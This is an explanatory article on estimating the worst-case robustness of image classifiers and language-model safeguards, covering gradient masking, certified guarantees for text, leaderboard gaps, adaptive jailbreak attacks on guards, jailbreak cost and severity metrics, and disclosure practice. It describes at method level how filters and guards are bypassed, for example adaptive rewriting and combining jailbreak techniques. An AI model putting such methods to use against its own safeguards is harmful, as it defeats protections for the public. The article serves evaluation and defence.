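*Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) proposed estimating the constant by sampling. To compute their score, CLEVER, they measure the length of the margin's gradient at 1,024 random points around the image, keep the largest value, and repeat this 500 times. They then fit an extreme-value distribution with a finite upper end to the 500 maximums and use the estimated upper end in place of $L_j$ in the formula. CLEVER works on large networks and doesn't depend on any attack.

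The largest sampled gradient can't exceed the true maximum and is usually lower. If the estimate of $L_j$ is too low, the guaranteed distance is too large, and an adversarial example may exist within it. The fitted distribution is meant to correct for this, but it can only extrapolate from the sampled gradients.

The original results already contained false guarantees. For Inception-v3, a network for ImageNet photographs, the L2 score was larger than the change in a successful attack on up to 25% of images, so each of those images had a failing variant inside the supposedly safe distance. For two other ImageNet networks, this happened on at most 4% of images. Weng and colleagues stress that the differences were fairly small. In a statistical test, the distribution fitted the sampled gradients well for nearly every image, so a good fit evidently doesn't ensure that the estimated maximum is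 high enough.

Gradient masking can make the error arbitrarily large. In *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, Goodfellow (2018) considered adding a first layer that rounds each pixel to one of 255 levels. This layer barely affects the image or the network's answers, but its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Every gradient that CLEVER samples is then zero, so it scores a fragile network as perfectly robust.

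CLEVER's theory excludes functions with sudden jumps, so Goodfellow also considered replacing each jump with a very steep ramp. The theory then applies, but if the ramps are narrow enough, the samples will almost certainly miss them. For example, CLEVER's 512,000 random points around a CIFAR-10 image contain about 1.6 billion pixel values. If the ramps take up a trillionth of each pixel's range, there is a 99.8% chance that none of those values lies on a ramp.

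A follow-up paper, *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018), replied that CLEVER uses logits, which avoids one common cause of vanishing gradients, and that sampling over a wide area probably avoids gradient masking confined to a small region. It conceded that layers without a usable gradient remained a concern. Goodfellow wrote in summary that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound."

Randomised smoothing also relies on samples but uses them to bound a probability, while CLEVER uses them to estimate a maximum, which could lie at an unsampled point.

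The same limitation affects newer work. Khan and colleagues start from classifiers that compare an input with stored examples, which allow an exact and very fast certificate. For photographs, these classifiers first need a neural network to turn the image into useful features. If that network can stretch distances by at most a factor of $L$, a certified distance of $\epsilon$ between features becomes $\epsilon/L$ between images. They encourage a low $L$ in training by penalising violations at randomly sampled points, so they describe the resulting robustness as empirical rather than certified.

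### Guarantees for text

No comparable proof covers an attacker who can write anything. A verifier needs an exact description of the allowed inputs, and nobody has a formula for "every message with the same harmful purpose". Network size is another obstacle. Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, are hard to verify, so the designers of the 2026 competition's ViT benchmark kept its two image classifiers small. The classifiers have at most three layers and 76,000 parameters, while large language models have billions of parameters.

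The competition's text benchmark, safeNLP, shows what a verifier can currently do. One of its two datasets contains questions about whether the user is talking to a robot, and the other contains medical queries. The designers took each sentence of the class they wanted to protect and generated variants with typing errors, changed words and new phrasings. A language model turned each variant into a list of numbers, which the benchmark represents with 30 values. The verifier had to prove that a small network gives the correct label everywhere in the smallest box containing all the variants.

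Such a proof covers infinitely many points, but not every rewording of the sentence. A phrasing the designers didn't generate may fall outside the box, and part of the box may not correspond to any sentence. The proof also takes the language model's numbers as given. The designers suggest using verified networks to screen inputs to larger systems, but an attacker who writes a new phrasing could still get past them.

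Guarantees are easier to obtain when the attacker can make only a few specified edits. If each of 20 words has five allowed substitutes, there are $6^{20}$ versions of the sentence, or about 3.7 quadrillion. Interval bounds can cover them all by using a box for each word that contains its embedding and those of its substitutes. Whether the substitutes preserve the meaning depends on the list, and the proof doesn't cover any word that isn't on it.

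Smoothing can also be applied to text by classifying many copies of a message, each keeping only a random selection of its tokens, and taking a vote. Suppose a message has 100 tokens and each copy keeps 10. If an attacker replaces three tokens, about 73% of the copies contain none of the replacements, so the attacker can change at most 27% of the votes. A label with at least 80% of the votes keeps at least 53% and still wins. With four replacements, the attacker might change 35%, so 80% of the votes is no longer enough to guarantee the label. The guarantee covers all replacements of three tokens, even ones that make a harmful message harmless, so it sometimes certifies a label that has become wrong.

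A filter can also guarantee resistance to added text. Suppose attackers may only append up to 20 tokens to a harmful message. The system runs its filter on the submitted message and on the 20 shorter versions made by removing the last 1 to 20 tokens, and blocks the message if the filter flags any of them. One of these 21 texts is the original harmful message, so if the filter catches the original, the system catches it with any permitted ending. The worst-case failure rate is therefore no higher than the filter's false negative rate on the original messages.

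Checking multiple versions of each message takes more computation and causes more false alarms. A filter that wrongly flags 0.1% of texts could block up to 2.1% of harmless messages if it checks 21 versions of each. If attackers can insert up to three tokens anywhere, the filter must check about 167,000 versions of a submitted message of 100 tokens. Even then, the guarantee does not cover an attacker who rewords the message.

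## How worst-case estimates compare with benchmark accuracy

Few classifiers have robustness proofs or have undergone long attacks by experts. Most have only a benchmark score, which is either accuracy on ordinary test inputs or accuracy under a standard attack. Either score can be far from the best worst-case estimate and can rank classifiers in the wrong order.

### Clean and robust accuracy

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that lists image classifiers' clean accuracy next to their robust accuracy under AutoAttack, a package of four attacks with fixed settings. The table shows the leader in each of RobustBench's four categories in July 2026, as reported in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026). CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

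| Dataset and limit | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Clean error | Worst-case failure rate, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 6.4% | 24.7% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 4.5% | 12.7% |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 24.9% | 55.2% |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 21.2% | 37.9% |

All four leaders use MeanSparse, which suppresses small variations in the internal features of an adversarially trained network. The leaderboard had no classifier newer than 2024.

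The worst-case failure rate is at least 3.9 times the clean error in the first row and 1.8 times in the last, so no fixed multiple converts one into the other. Clean accuracy is also a poor guide to which classifier is more robust. Croce and Hein tested 25 CIFAR-10 classifiers, all built to resist attacks, at a perturbation limit of 8/255. The seven with the highest clean accuracy all ranked 16th or lower under AutoAttack. The mismatch is most extreme for ordinary classifiers: *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) found that accuracy collapsed under AutoAttack for nearly all models without adversarial training.

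Robust classifiers also have lower clean accuracy than ordinary ones, and papers about them rarely show how much lower. Bunzel compared 186 classifiers from RobustBench with ordinary ones. Comparison with the best ordinary classifier measures how much accuracy a user loses by choosing a robust one, while comparison with an ordinary classifier of the same design comes closer to isolating the effect of adversarial training. The table gives the average loss of clean accuracy in percentage points.

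| Category | Robust classifiers | Against the best ordinary classifier | Against the same or a similar design | Exact design matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity | 98 | 12.0 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 20 | 7.7 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity | 38 | 29.5 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity | 30 | 17.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

The 17.5-point figure for CIFAR-100 is probably too high. Bunzel puts the leader in that category 20.21 points below an ordinary network of similar design, which implies that the ordinary network scores 95.34%, the accuracy Bunzel gives for that design on CIFAR-10. A related design scores 80.75% on CIFAR-100, which would make the leader's loss about 5.6 points. The average over exact matches avoids this problem but covers only ten classifiers.

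The ImageNet figure may be too low, because Bunzel used ordinary networks trained with their original recipes even where better recipes now exist. Some robust classifiers, especially for CIFAR-10, were also trained on extra data, which can hide part of the accuracy lost to adversarial training.

The gap in clean accuracy between robust and ordinary classifiers has narrowed. On ImageNet, the robust classifiers published in 2019 averaged 25.0 points below that year's best ordinary classifier. By 2024 the gap was 13.7 points. On CIFAR-10 it fell from 12.4 to 8.1 points over the same period.

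As Goodfellow argued, whether a robust classifier's lower clean accuracy is worth accepting depends on how often attackers are present. The best ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier has a clean accuracy of 99.5%. If that classifier fails on every attacked image, the RobustBench leader makes fewer mistakes overall when attackers supply more than about 7.3% of the images. This threshold is lower if mistakes caused by attackers do more harm than ordinary ones.

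### Published robust accuracy after a second test

A published robust accuracy depends on the attack that the classifier's developers chose. When Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published classifiers, all but one scored lower than published. Thirteen scored more than 10 points lower, and 8 of those scored more than 30 points lower. The one exception scored 0.03 points higher. Its developers had already attacked it with 180 restarts of 200-step PGD, which takes far more computation than AutoAttack.

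Across the 25 CIFAR-10 classifiers, accuracy fell by a median of 4.0 points and a mean of 11.5. The mean was higher because a few classifiers, including most of the apparent leaders, had very large drops.

| Rank by published accuracy | Published accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Rank under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.7% | 36.45% | 17 |
| 2 | 66.9% | 26.93% | 22 |
| 3 | 62.5% | 59.53% | 1 |
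| 4 | 60.6% | 36.64% | 16 |
| 5 | 58.6% | 29.35% | 21 |

The Spearman rank correlation between published accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack is 0.38, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Seven classifiers had a higher published accuracy than the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues but a lower accuracy under AutoAttack. Someone who chose among these defences by published accuracy would often have picked one worse than this standard method.

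Among the 16 classifiers whose accuracy fell by less than 10 points, the rank correlation is 0.96. Published accuracies were therefore a good guide to the order of classifiers that their developers had tested reasonably well, but readers of the original papers couldn't easily have known which classifiers those were.

The comparison is imperfect because some developers had tested on only part of the test set, and Croce and Hein retrained some classifiers from released code when the originals weren't available. These differences could account for a point or two in some cases, but hardly for falls of 30 points. Classifiers that make random choices did no better, with accuracy falling by more than 10 points in seven of nine tests.

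One network for handwritten digits allows a check on AutoAttack, because its developers trained it so that its robustness could be proved. Its published accuracy under attack was 96.38%, and AutoAttack lowered this to 93.96%. Robustness has been proved for 93.32% of the images, so the published accuracy was between 2.4 and 3.1 points too high, and AutoAttack's result was at most 0.64 points too high. Most networks don't allow such a precise check, and AutoAttack is sometimes much further off. Talluri cites an attack called Margin Decomposition that did better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defences. It was designed for a kind of gradient masking in which one part of the loss dominates the gradient.

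### Static and adaptive attacks on text guards

Text guards are classifiers or other programs that protect a language model from harmful requests. In *Self-Evolving Defense*, Le, Gondi and colleagues (2026) tested four existing guards with static attack sets and with adaptive attacks. The guards were Llama Guard 3, a classifier from Meta; SafeHarbor, which retrieves safety rules from a stored memory of risks; and DRIFT and GuardAgent, which were built to protect agents that use software tools.

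The table shows attack success rates for requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, when the guards protected the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The static attacks used either the plain requests or attack prompts prepared in advance. In the adaptive attacks, X-Teaming and AutoDAN-Turbo, a program rewrote each request in response to the guarded model's answers, up to a fixed number of queries.

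| Attack | No guard | Llama Guard 3 | SafeHarbor | DRIFT | GuardAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static: plain requests | 25.9% | 2.8% | 15.0% | 24.1% | 23.4% |
| Static: prepared prompts | 25.6% | 8.2% | 9.6% | 16.6% | 18.2% |
| Adaptive: X-Teaming | 50.0% | 39.9% | 35.2% | 50.7% | 47.4% |
| Adaptive: AutoDAN-Turbo | 98.0% | 97.9% | 93.4% | 79.7% | 87.8% |

Llama Guard 3 prevented 89% of the successes with plain requests and 68% of those with prepared prompts, but only 20% of X-Teaming's and about 0.1% of AutoDAN-Turbo's. Nasr and colleagues found a similar contrast with prompt injection filters. Llama Guard 3 also went from best of the four guards against plain requests to worst against AutoDAN-Turbo, and the order of all four in the first row is exactly reversed in the last. X-Teaming changed the order much less, so a ranking under one adaptive attack may not hold under another.

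The guard may have blocked some attempts even though the success rate fell only from 98.0% to 97.9%. Suppose each rewritten request has a 10% chance of success and a guard halves this to 5%. An attacker with 50 independent attempts still succeeds 92.3% of the time, down from 99.5%. Success rates near 100% hide most of a guard's effect on single attempts, but they describe what a persistent attacker can achieve.

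Llama Guard 3's effect also depends on the language model it protects. With Kimi K3, it reduced X-Teaming's success rate from 28.1% to 15.6%. With GLM-5.2, it reduced AutoDAN-Turbo's success rate only from 30.3% to 29.3%. The near-total failure against AutoDAN-Turbo on DeepSeek-V4-Flash is therefore a result for one combination of guard, model and attack, not a general failure rate.

Results can differ almost as much between static test sets. On WildJailbreak, another collection of attack prompts, Llama Guard 3 lowered the attack success rate only from 31.4% to 29.3%. A developer who tested with WildJailbreak would have rated the guard as poor, even though it looked excellent on plain HarmBench requests.

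Le and colleagues' own defence stores lessons from earlier attacks and adds the relevant ones to the model's instructions. It lowered attack success on DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 7.8% for X-Teaming and 17.8% for AutoDAN-Turbo. These rates are much lower than those of the other guards, but they come from two general-purpose attacks and are only lower bounds on the worst-case success rate. An attacker who knew about the stored lessons might target them, and Le and colleagues mention that attackers can poison the memories of systems that learn from experience.

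### Planted weak points

Robust accuracy is an average over test images, so it doesn't show how small a change would have been enough to make the model misclassify the weakest ones. In *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, Jung and Szyller (2026) propose looking for unusually weak points by planting them. They borrow the idea from privacy research, where auditors add special examples, called canaries, to the training data and measure how much the trained model reveals about them.

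The audit starts with an ordinary reference run, in which the auditor trains a network with the defence on unmodified data. For each training image, the auditor finds the wrong label with the highest logit and computes the margin $m(x)$, the correct label's logit minus that one. The auditor then estimates the smallest margin that an attacker could produce within the limit:

$$m(x) - \epsilon\,\lVert\nabla_x m(x)\rVert_1.$$

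This calculation is exact for logistic regression, and applying it to a deep network treats the network's margin as if it changed linearly. The auditor picks the images with the lowest estimates, typically 1% of the training set, and replaces their correct labels with the chosen wrong ones without changing the images.

Next, the auditor trains a new network on the altered data and checks which canaries the network has learned to mislabel. The auditor then runs a 20-step PGD attack on each of those canaries to try to restore its original label. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10, with perturbations limited to 8/255, for standard adversarial training and two variants.

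| Training method | Robust accuracy on test images | Attack success on test images | Canaries with the wrong label learned | Original label restored, among those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 51.3% | 36.8% | 67.4% | 91.1% |
| MART | 52.7% | 35.5% | 80.6% | 88.6% |
| TRADES | 49.8% | 38.7% | 98.0% | 64.3% |

The three networks have similar robust accuracy, but their audit results differ considerably. In the network trained with standard adversarial training, the attack restored 61.1% of the learned canaries even at half the usual limit. For TRADES, the auditors also moved the canaries closer to the boundary between the two labels and retrained, and after two rounds the restored share rose from 64.3% to 73.8%.

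Jung and Szyller conclude that ordinary tests miss systematic weaknesses. The gap between 36.8% and 91.1% is weaker evidence for this than it appears, because a canary has a wrong label that the network had to memorise. Its neighbours in the training data mostly have the correct label, so a small change would plausibly bring that label back. An attack on an ordinary test image instead has to turn a correct label into a wrong one.

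Their control experiment supports this explanation. When they chose both the images and the wrong labels at random, the standard network learned only 3% of the 500 canaries (15), but the attack still restored 80% of those (12). Most of the high success rate therefore seems to come from planting wrong labels, and choosing vulnerable images mainly helps the network learn those labels. The 91.1% is neither an estimate of the failure rate for the most vulnerable test images nor a lower bound on the worst-case failure rate.

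The results may also vary between training runs, since each experiment used one fixed random seed. With standard adversarial training, the restored share was 91.1% when 1% of the training images were canaries, 75.6% at 2%, 80.0% at 3% and 86.5% at 5%. This irregular pattern may be partly due to chance.

The audit still showed that an average certified radius can hide points with almost no protection. For a network protected by randomised smoothing, the average certified L2 radius was 0.449 for ordinary images and 0.061 for canaries. The attack did not restore any canary's original label within its certified radius, so the audit found no error in the guarantees.

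An auditor needs the training data, the training procedure and enough computation for at least one full training run. Choosing canaries with a reference network takes another run, and so does each round of moving them. An outside tester who has only the finished classifier can't do any of this. Even the developer must test a newly trained network. With standard adversarial training, the canaries lowered that network's clean accuracy from 84.2% to 81.2%.

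To find the most vulnerable real test images, a tester can run a minimum-distance attack such as FAB and sort the images by the size of the change it finds, which requires no retraining.

### When a benchmark is still useful

A benchmark can overestimate robustness and still rank classifiers in roughly the right order, but this depends heavily on the attack. In Croce and Hein's results for the 25 CIFAR-10 classifiers, accuracy under the targeted version of APGD alone gives almost the same ranking as the full AutoAttack, with a rank correlation of 0.998. The correlation is only 0.17 for APGD with cross-entropy. One network ranked first under that attack, with 89.5% accuracy, although that network's accuracy under the full AutoAttack was zero.

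Some of the agreement arises because AutoAttack includes both attacks. Even so, one component was enough to rank these classifiers, and another was nearly useless because of gradient masking.

Other scores that are quick to compute don't use an attack. Talluri tested the Robustness Diagnostic Index (RDI), which measures how well a network's internal features separate the classes and takes about a thirtieth as long as PGD. On ten classifiers, the RDI and AutoAttack rankings had a Kendall's tau of about 0.82. Kendall's tau is the number of pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Ten classifiers make 45 pairs, so 0.82 means the two rankings disagreed on about four of them.

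That is good enough for deciding which classifiers to test first but weak support for choosing between two close competitors, and the sample of ten is small. Talluri also notes that RDI's developers had tested it only on convolutional networks, so it may not work on transformers.

A weaker attack is sometimes better for ranking classifiers. The full AutoAttack can't distinguish between ordinary classifiers if it reduces the accuracy of nearly all of them to almost zero, so *Beyond Accuracy* used FGSM and PGD instead. Under two of the training setups it compared, robustness improved against these milder attacks but stayed the same against AutoAttack. The differences weren't statistically significant, but they illustrate the risk that a gain under a mild attack disappears under a stronger one.

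Small differences on a leaderboard also mean little, because with 10,000 test images, a robust accuracy of 75% has a margin of error of about 0.85 points. The ranking can also change with the size and type of perturbation allowed, as Scionis and colleagues found when they varied the limit. Talluri reports a gap of 23.5 points between the average and worst accuracy of leading classifiers across several norms.

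Static attack sets work well as regression tests, which check whether a change to a system has broken something that used to work. Because the inputs stay the same, results from before and after the change are easy to compare. If a guard blocked 97% of a stored set of attacks last month but only 90% after retraining, its developers should find out why before releasing it. A score that stays at 97% gives little reassurance, however, because the guard may have become weaker against attacks outside the set.

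Benchmark scores are also useful for screening, because a bad score is enough to reject a guard. Llama Guard 3's score of 29.3% on WildJailbreak showed that DeepSeek-V4-Flash needed more protection, without the effort of running an adaptive attack.

The main objection to a standard attack is that developers can tailor classifiers to it, either deliberately by training against it or unintentionally by selecting the model with the best score. Suppose a team trains 20 versions of a classifier, each with a true robust accuracy of 60%. AutoAttack misses a few failures on each, so the measured accuracies range from 60.5% to 64%. The team publishes the version that scored 64%, which is the one on which AutoAttack missed the most failures. As more teams do this, leaderboard scores can rise without any gain in robustness.

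RobustBench acknowledges that new defences may adapt too closely to AutoAttack. It therefore accepts results from adaptive attacks and aims to show the lowest accuracy found so far for each classifier. It also restricts the kinds of classifier it considers, and argues that a standard attack is accurate in most cases under these restrictions. Defences that don't meet the restrictions need separate tests.

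Some evidence suggests that adversarially trained image classifiers have so far adapted only slightly to AutoAttack under the L-infinity norm. If they had adapted closely, a different combination of attacks should find many more failures. The combination Scionis and colleagues built found slightly fewer than AutoAttack on average at the usual L-infinity limit, though it found more under L2. This is only a partial check, because their pool of attacks includes a version of APGD, which AutoAttack also uses, and may miss the same failures. A stronger check would use attacks that the developers had never seen, chosen after the classifier was final.

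## Reporting the estimate and deciding what it supports

Someone deciding whether to use a classifier needs to know its measured failure rate and the definitions, threshold and attacks used to measure it.

### What a usable report contains

The table shows what testers might report for an imaginary filter that screens requests to a language model.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| System tested | Filter and language model together, with the settings used in the public service on November 2 |
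| Failure | A harmful request gets at least half the detail an unprotected model would give, confirmed by two people |
| Threat model | Attackers can send any text, know the design, and see only answers and refusals |
| Threshold | Flags scores above 0.82, with a false positive rate of 0.1% (100 of 100,000 harmless requests) |
| Attacks and budgets | Automated search with 10,000 queries per request, then six experts for 40 hours each |
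| Budget curve | The search broke 31 of 400 requests within 100 queries, 52 within 1,000 and 58 within 10,000 |
| Result | The experts broke 8 more, so the failure rate is at least 16.5% (95% interval 13% to 20%) |
| Diagnostics | With the filter off, the same search broke 392 of the 400 requests |
| Found but not counted | 11 answers that the grader flagged but people rejected, and 4 successes that relied on a software bug, since fixed |

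The last row lets readers apply their own rules. Someone who thinks the bug should count can add the four successes and get 17.5%.

Stating which system was tested prevents the common mistake of applying the results to a different system. UK AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that the testers switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results show what the models can do, not what a member of the public could get from them.

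A report should give the false positive rate alongside the failure rate. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that scores models on refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. A combined score is convenient for ranking, but a buyer needs the two rates separately.

### What the interval leaves out

The interval of 13% to 20% accounts for random variation in which 400 requests were sampled, but not for attacks that nobody ran. A better search might find successful attacks for 40% of the same requests.

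A test by the nonprofit FAR.AI shows how large the difference can be. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) built jailbreaks by combining 67 known techniques. They drew 1,000 combinations at random from more than 100 million, and an experienced attacker chose another 500. They called a combination a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks.

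Against Grok 4.5, 6.3% of the random combinations (63) were universal jailbreaks, with a 95% interval of 5.0% to 8.0%. Of the expert's combinations, 77% (385) were universal. The interval fairly described random combinations, but not the ones a skilled attacker would choose.

None of the 1,500 combinations was universal against GPT-5.6 Sol. A few days before that test, *U.K. agency finds 'universal jailbreaks'* (Kahn, 2026) reported that UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks for the model. The two results are compatible because Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the target's answers and, according to the security company Penligent, OpenAI had already mitigated the specific jailbreaks that UK AISI reported before the launch.

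FAR.AI's tests found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Opus 4.8 either, but *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) found that the strongest adaptive search broke the model on about 11% of 7,826 harmful requests, while static disguises almost never worked. With that many requests, the sampling error is only about 0.7 percentage points, but a stronger search could raise the rate well above 11%.

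No formula gives an interval for this second kind of uncertainty, but testers can report the result as a lower bound, list the kinds of attack they left out, and state how many more failures they found when they added the last kind of attack.

### Success, cost and time

Gray Swan, FAR.AI and UK AISI report the strength of safeguards in three different units. All three test whole systems, so none of the figures below is a failure rate for a classifier alone. Anthropic, for instance, relies on access controls, safety training and after-the-fact monitoring as well as classifiers.

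Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the chance that a single attempt breaks a model. In December 2026 it listed GPT-6.2 Astra at 1.4% for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological weapons, and Gemini 4 Neon at 5.7% and 6.2%. Single-attempt rates make it easy to compare many models (each of these two benchmarks covers 54), but they are a poor guide to how often someone who keeps trying will succeed, since success over many attempts depends on how much the chance varies between requests.

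It also hides differences between attackers. In results from Gray Swan's public contests, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, and 2.8% of the attempts succeeded. Only 1,179 of them, about a quarter of the people, broke a model, but they averaged 133 breaks each. Some of the others may have given up early, so the figures don't separate skill from persistence.

FAR.AI instead estimates the cost of finding a universal jailbreak. In July 2026 the average was $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the team found none and estimated a cost above $14,200. These figures cover queries to the model, for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools.

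The estimated price of a universal jailbreak depends heavily on how one calculates it. For cyberattacks with Grok 4.5, FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives $24, apparently the total spending divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. The technical report also estimates what an attacker would spend to find one and confirm that it works reliably: $206 if the attacker first screens each combination on eight requests, and $954 if the attacker runs the full test on every combination. The ranking of the models stayed the same under all the settings that Timm and colleagues tried, so it deserves more trust than the prices.

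Timm and colleagues write that they are 95% confident an attacker would have to spend at least $14,200 to find a universal jailbreak, but this is a bound on the average cost. They found no universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations, which means, with 95% confidence, that at most about 0.3% of combinations are universal. An attacker would then need to try at least 333 combinations on average. If the true share were 0.3%, an attacker would have a 26% chance of finding a universal jailbreak within the first 100 combinations, for about $4,300. The same $14,200 appears for every model and field where they found none, so it mostly reflects the size of the test.

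Grader errors may have hidden some jailbreaks. When people checked 600 answers, they found that the automatic grader had missed 23.6% of the real successes overall and 33% in biology. If it misses a third of successful answers, a jailbreak that works on every biological request will score about 67%, below the 75% needed to count as universal. These errors could partly explain why the random search found no universal jailbreaks in biology for any of the four models. They can't fully explain it, because an older model, Grok 4.3, had ten expert-made universal jailbreaks in biology. The grader may miss fewer of the clearest answers.

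UK AISI measures how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. Davies (2025) reported in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, that this time had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours for some models over six months. In one comparison, jailbreaking took 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. The experts eventually broke every system they tested. More capable models were not reliably harder to break, since capability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance.

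The latest figures are less exact. According to Penligent's account of OpenAI's system card, UK AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before launch, some of them within hours. Expert time is the most natural unit for measuring a skilled attacker's effort, but the measurement depends on who the experts are and which tools they have. As automated attacks improve, the same safeguard will take fewer hours to break.

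### Grading jailbreaks by severity

A universal jailbreak for designing weapons and a trick that produces one rude sentence both count as one break. The need for a common severity scale became obvious in June 2026, when the US government restricted access to Claude Fable 5 three days after its release because of a single cybersecurity jailbreak. The government lifted the restrictions on June 30, as AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76* recounts. Kahn reported that the GPT-5.6 jailbreaks appeared at least as severe, but this is hard to check without an agreed scale.

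In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, proposed a framework for grading jailbreaks by the capability they add, their scope, and how easy they are to deploy. According to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026), it resembles CVSS, the system security teams use to rate software flaws.

Anthropic had earlier published a draft for cyber jailbreaks that shows how such grading can work. Assessors score four things:

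- how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have
- how many different tasks it works on
- how little effort it takes to turn it into a working attack
- how easily attackers can find it

The sum gives a level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors can raise the level if the score seems to understate the danger, but they can't lower it. If the jailbreak adds nothing to existing tools, the level is 0 regardless of the other scores.

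A jailbreak's grade can change over time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak would have been serious if it had led a model to find the flaw before anyone else did. Today the same jailbreak would be at level 0, because every scanner detects the flaw.

Adding the scores can give a jailbreak that is easy to find the same total as a more dangerous one that is hard to find. A severity level also isn't a probability. Testers should report how many failures they found at each level and how much effort each one took to find.

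### A deployment decision

Suppose a service handles a billion requests a month and, in ordinary traffic, its filter lets through an average of one harmful request per million requests. The operator should expect about 1,000 failures a month.

Suppose 100 skilled attackers also use the system and share a universal jailbreak that works half the time. Each sends 200 harmful requests, spread evenly over 30 days. Together they cause 10,000 failures, ten times as many as everyone else, with 0.002% of the traffic. The one-in-a-million estimate did not reflect this risk because it came from traffic without these attackers.

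Monitoring might catch 5% of the attackers' successes, and the operator could ban the account each time. Engineers might also patch the jailbreak after six days. The table shows the expected number of failures the attackers cause in the month.

| Response | One account per attacker | Three accounts per attacker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Bans | 2,000 | 5,700 |
| Patch after six days | 2,000 | 2,000 |
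| Bans and patch | 1,300 | 2,000 |

Catching only 5% of successes removes 80% of the failures when each attacker has one account, because most attackers get caught long before their hundredth success. If each attacker has two spare accounts, much of that gain disappears. The patch works equally well however many accounts the attackers have.

However, the patch figures assume that nobody finds another jailbreak. If attackers find a replacement ten days after the patch, and it goes unpatched, the total with a patch alone rises from 2,000 to about 6,700. If an expert needs seven hours of work, or about a day, to find each new jailbreak, and each patch takes six days, attackers are without a working jailbreak only about one day in seven. Patching then does little unless it becomes much faster or new jailbreaks become much harder to find.

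Some developers may leave known jailbreaks unpatched. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) found that a public jailbreak written for DeepSeek's previous model worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

Whether 2,000 failures are acceptable depends on their severity. An operator might tolerate 2,000 insults but not 2,000 answers about biological weapons. Skilled attackers' successes are also likely to be more severe than accidental failures, because a universal jailbreak lets attackers ask a long series of questions and complete a project. Suppose one in 1,000 accidental failures gives someone real help with serious harm, and one in 50 of the attackers' successes does. Each month, the 1,000 accidental failures then produce one serious case and the attackers produce 200, or 26 in the one-account case with bans and a patch.

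If 26 is still too many, the operator can lower the decision threshold or restrict who may use the service. Lowering the threshold also blocks more harmless requests, about a million more a month if the false positive rate rises by 0.1 percentage points. Anthropic accepted more false alarms for Fable 5 than for earlier models. It also planned to block riskier security work, such as writing exploits, until it could better restrict access to trusted users.

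The benefit also depends on what else attackers can use. If they can break a similar model for $58, many will switch to it. This reduces what one developer can achieve alone, which is FAR.AI's main argument for a minimum standard that every developer should meet.

### What to publish

Buyers and governments can't compare safeguards if developers keep all their results private. Publishing results also puts pressure on developers whose safeguards are weak. FAR.AI found that the cost of breaking four leading models varied more than a hundredfold, which the developers' own comparisons with their earlier models would not have shown. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* argues that outside researchers need quick and safe ways to report jailbreaks, and that once disclosure is safe, policymakers, users and the public should learn that the jailbreak exists.

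The reasons for withholding attack details are also practical. People can copy a working jailbreak that they could never have found themselves, and making a jailbreak public raises its severity on Anthropic's scale. Publishing test items can also spoil the test, because developers may end up training on them. Gray Swan keeps its items private for this reason.

But secrecy makes errors harder to catch, since outsiders can't rerun an attack they haven't seen. FAR.AI compromised by publishing its methods, counts and error rates but removing operational details. It gave developers the full version before publication and offers it on request to governments, safety institutes and established security researchers. This approach seems a sensible default for hosted models.

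Security researchers have long told developers about software vulnerabilities before telling the public, and UK AISI has examined how far this practice could work for AI safeguards. It works less well for models whose weights anyone can download, because a patch doesn't reach the copies people already have. For those models, the attack details may need to stay private indefinitely.
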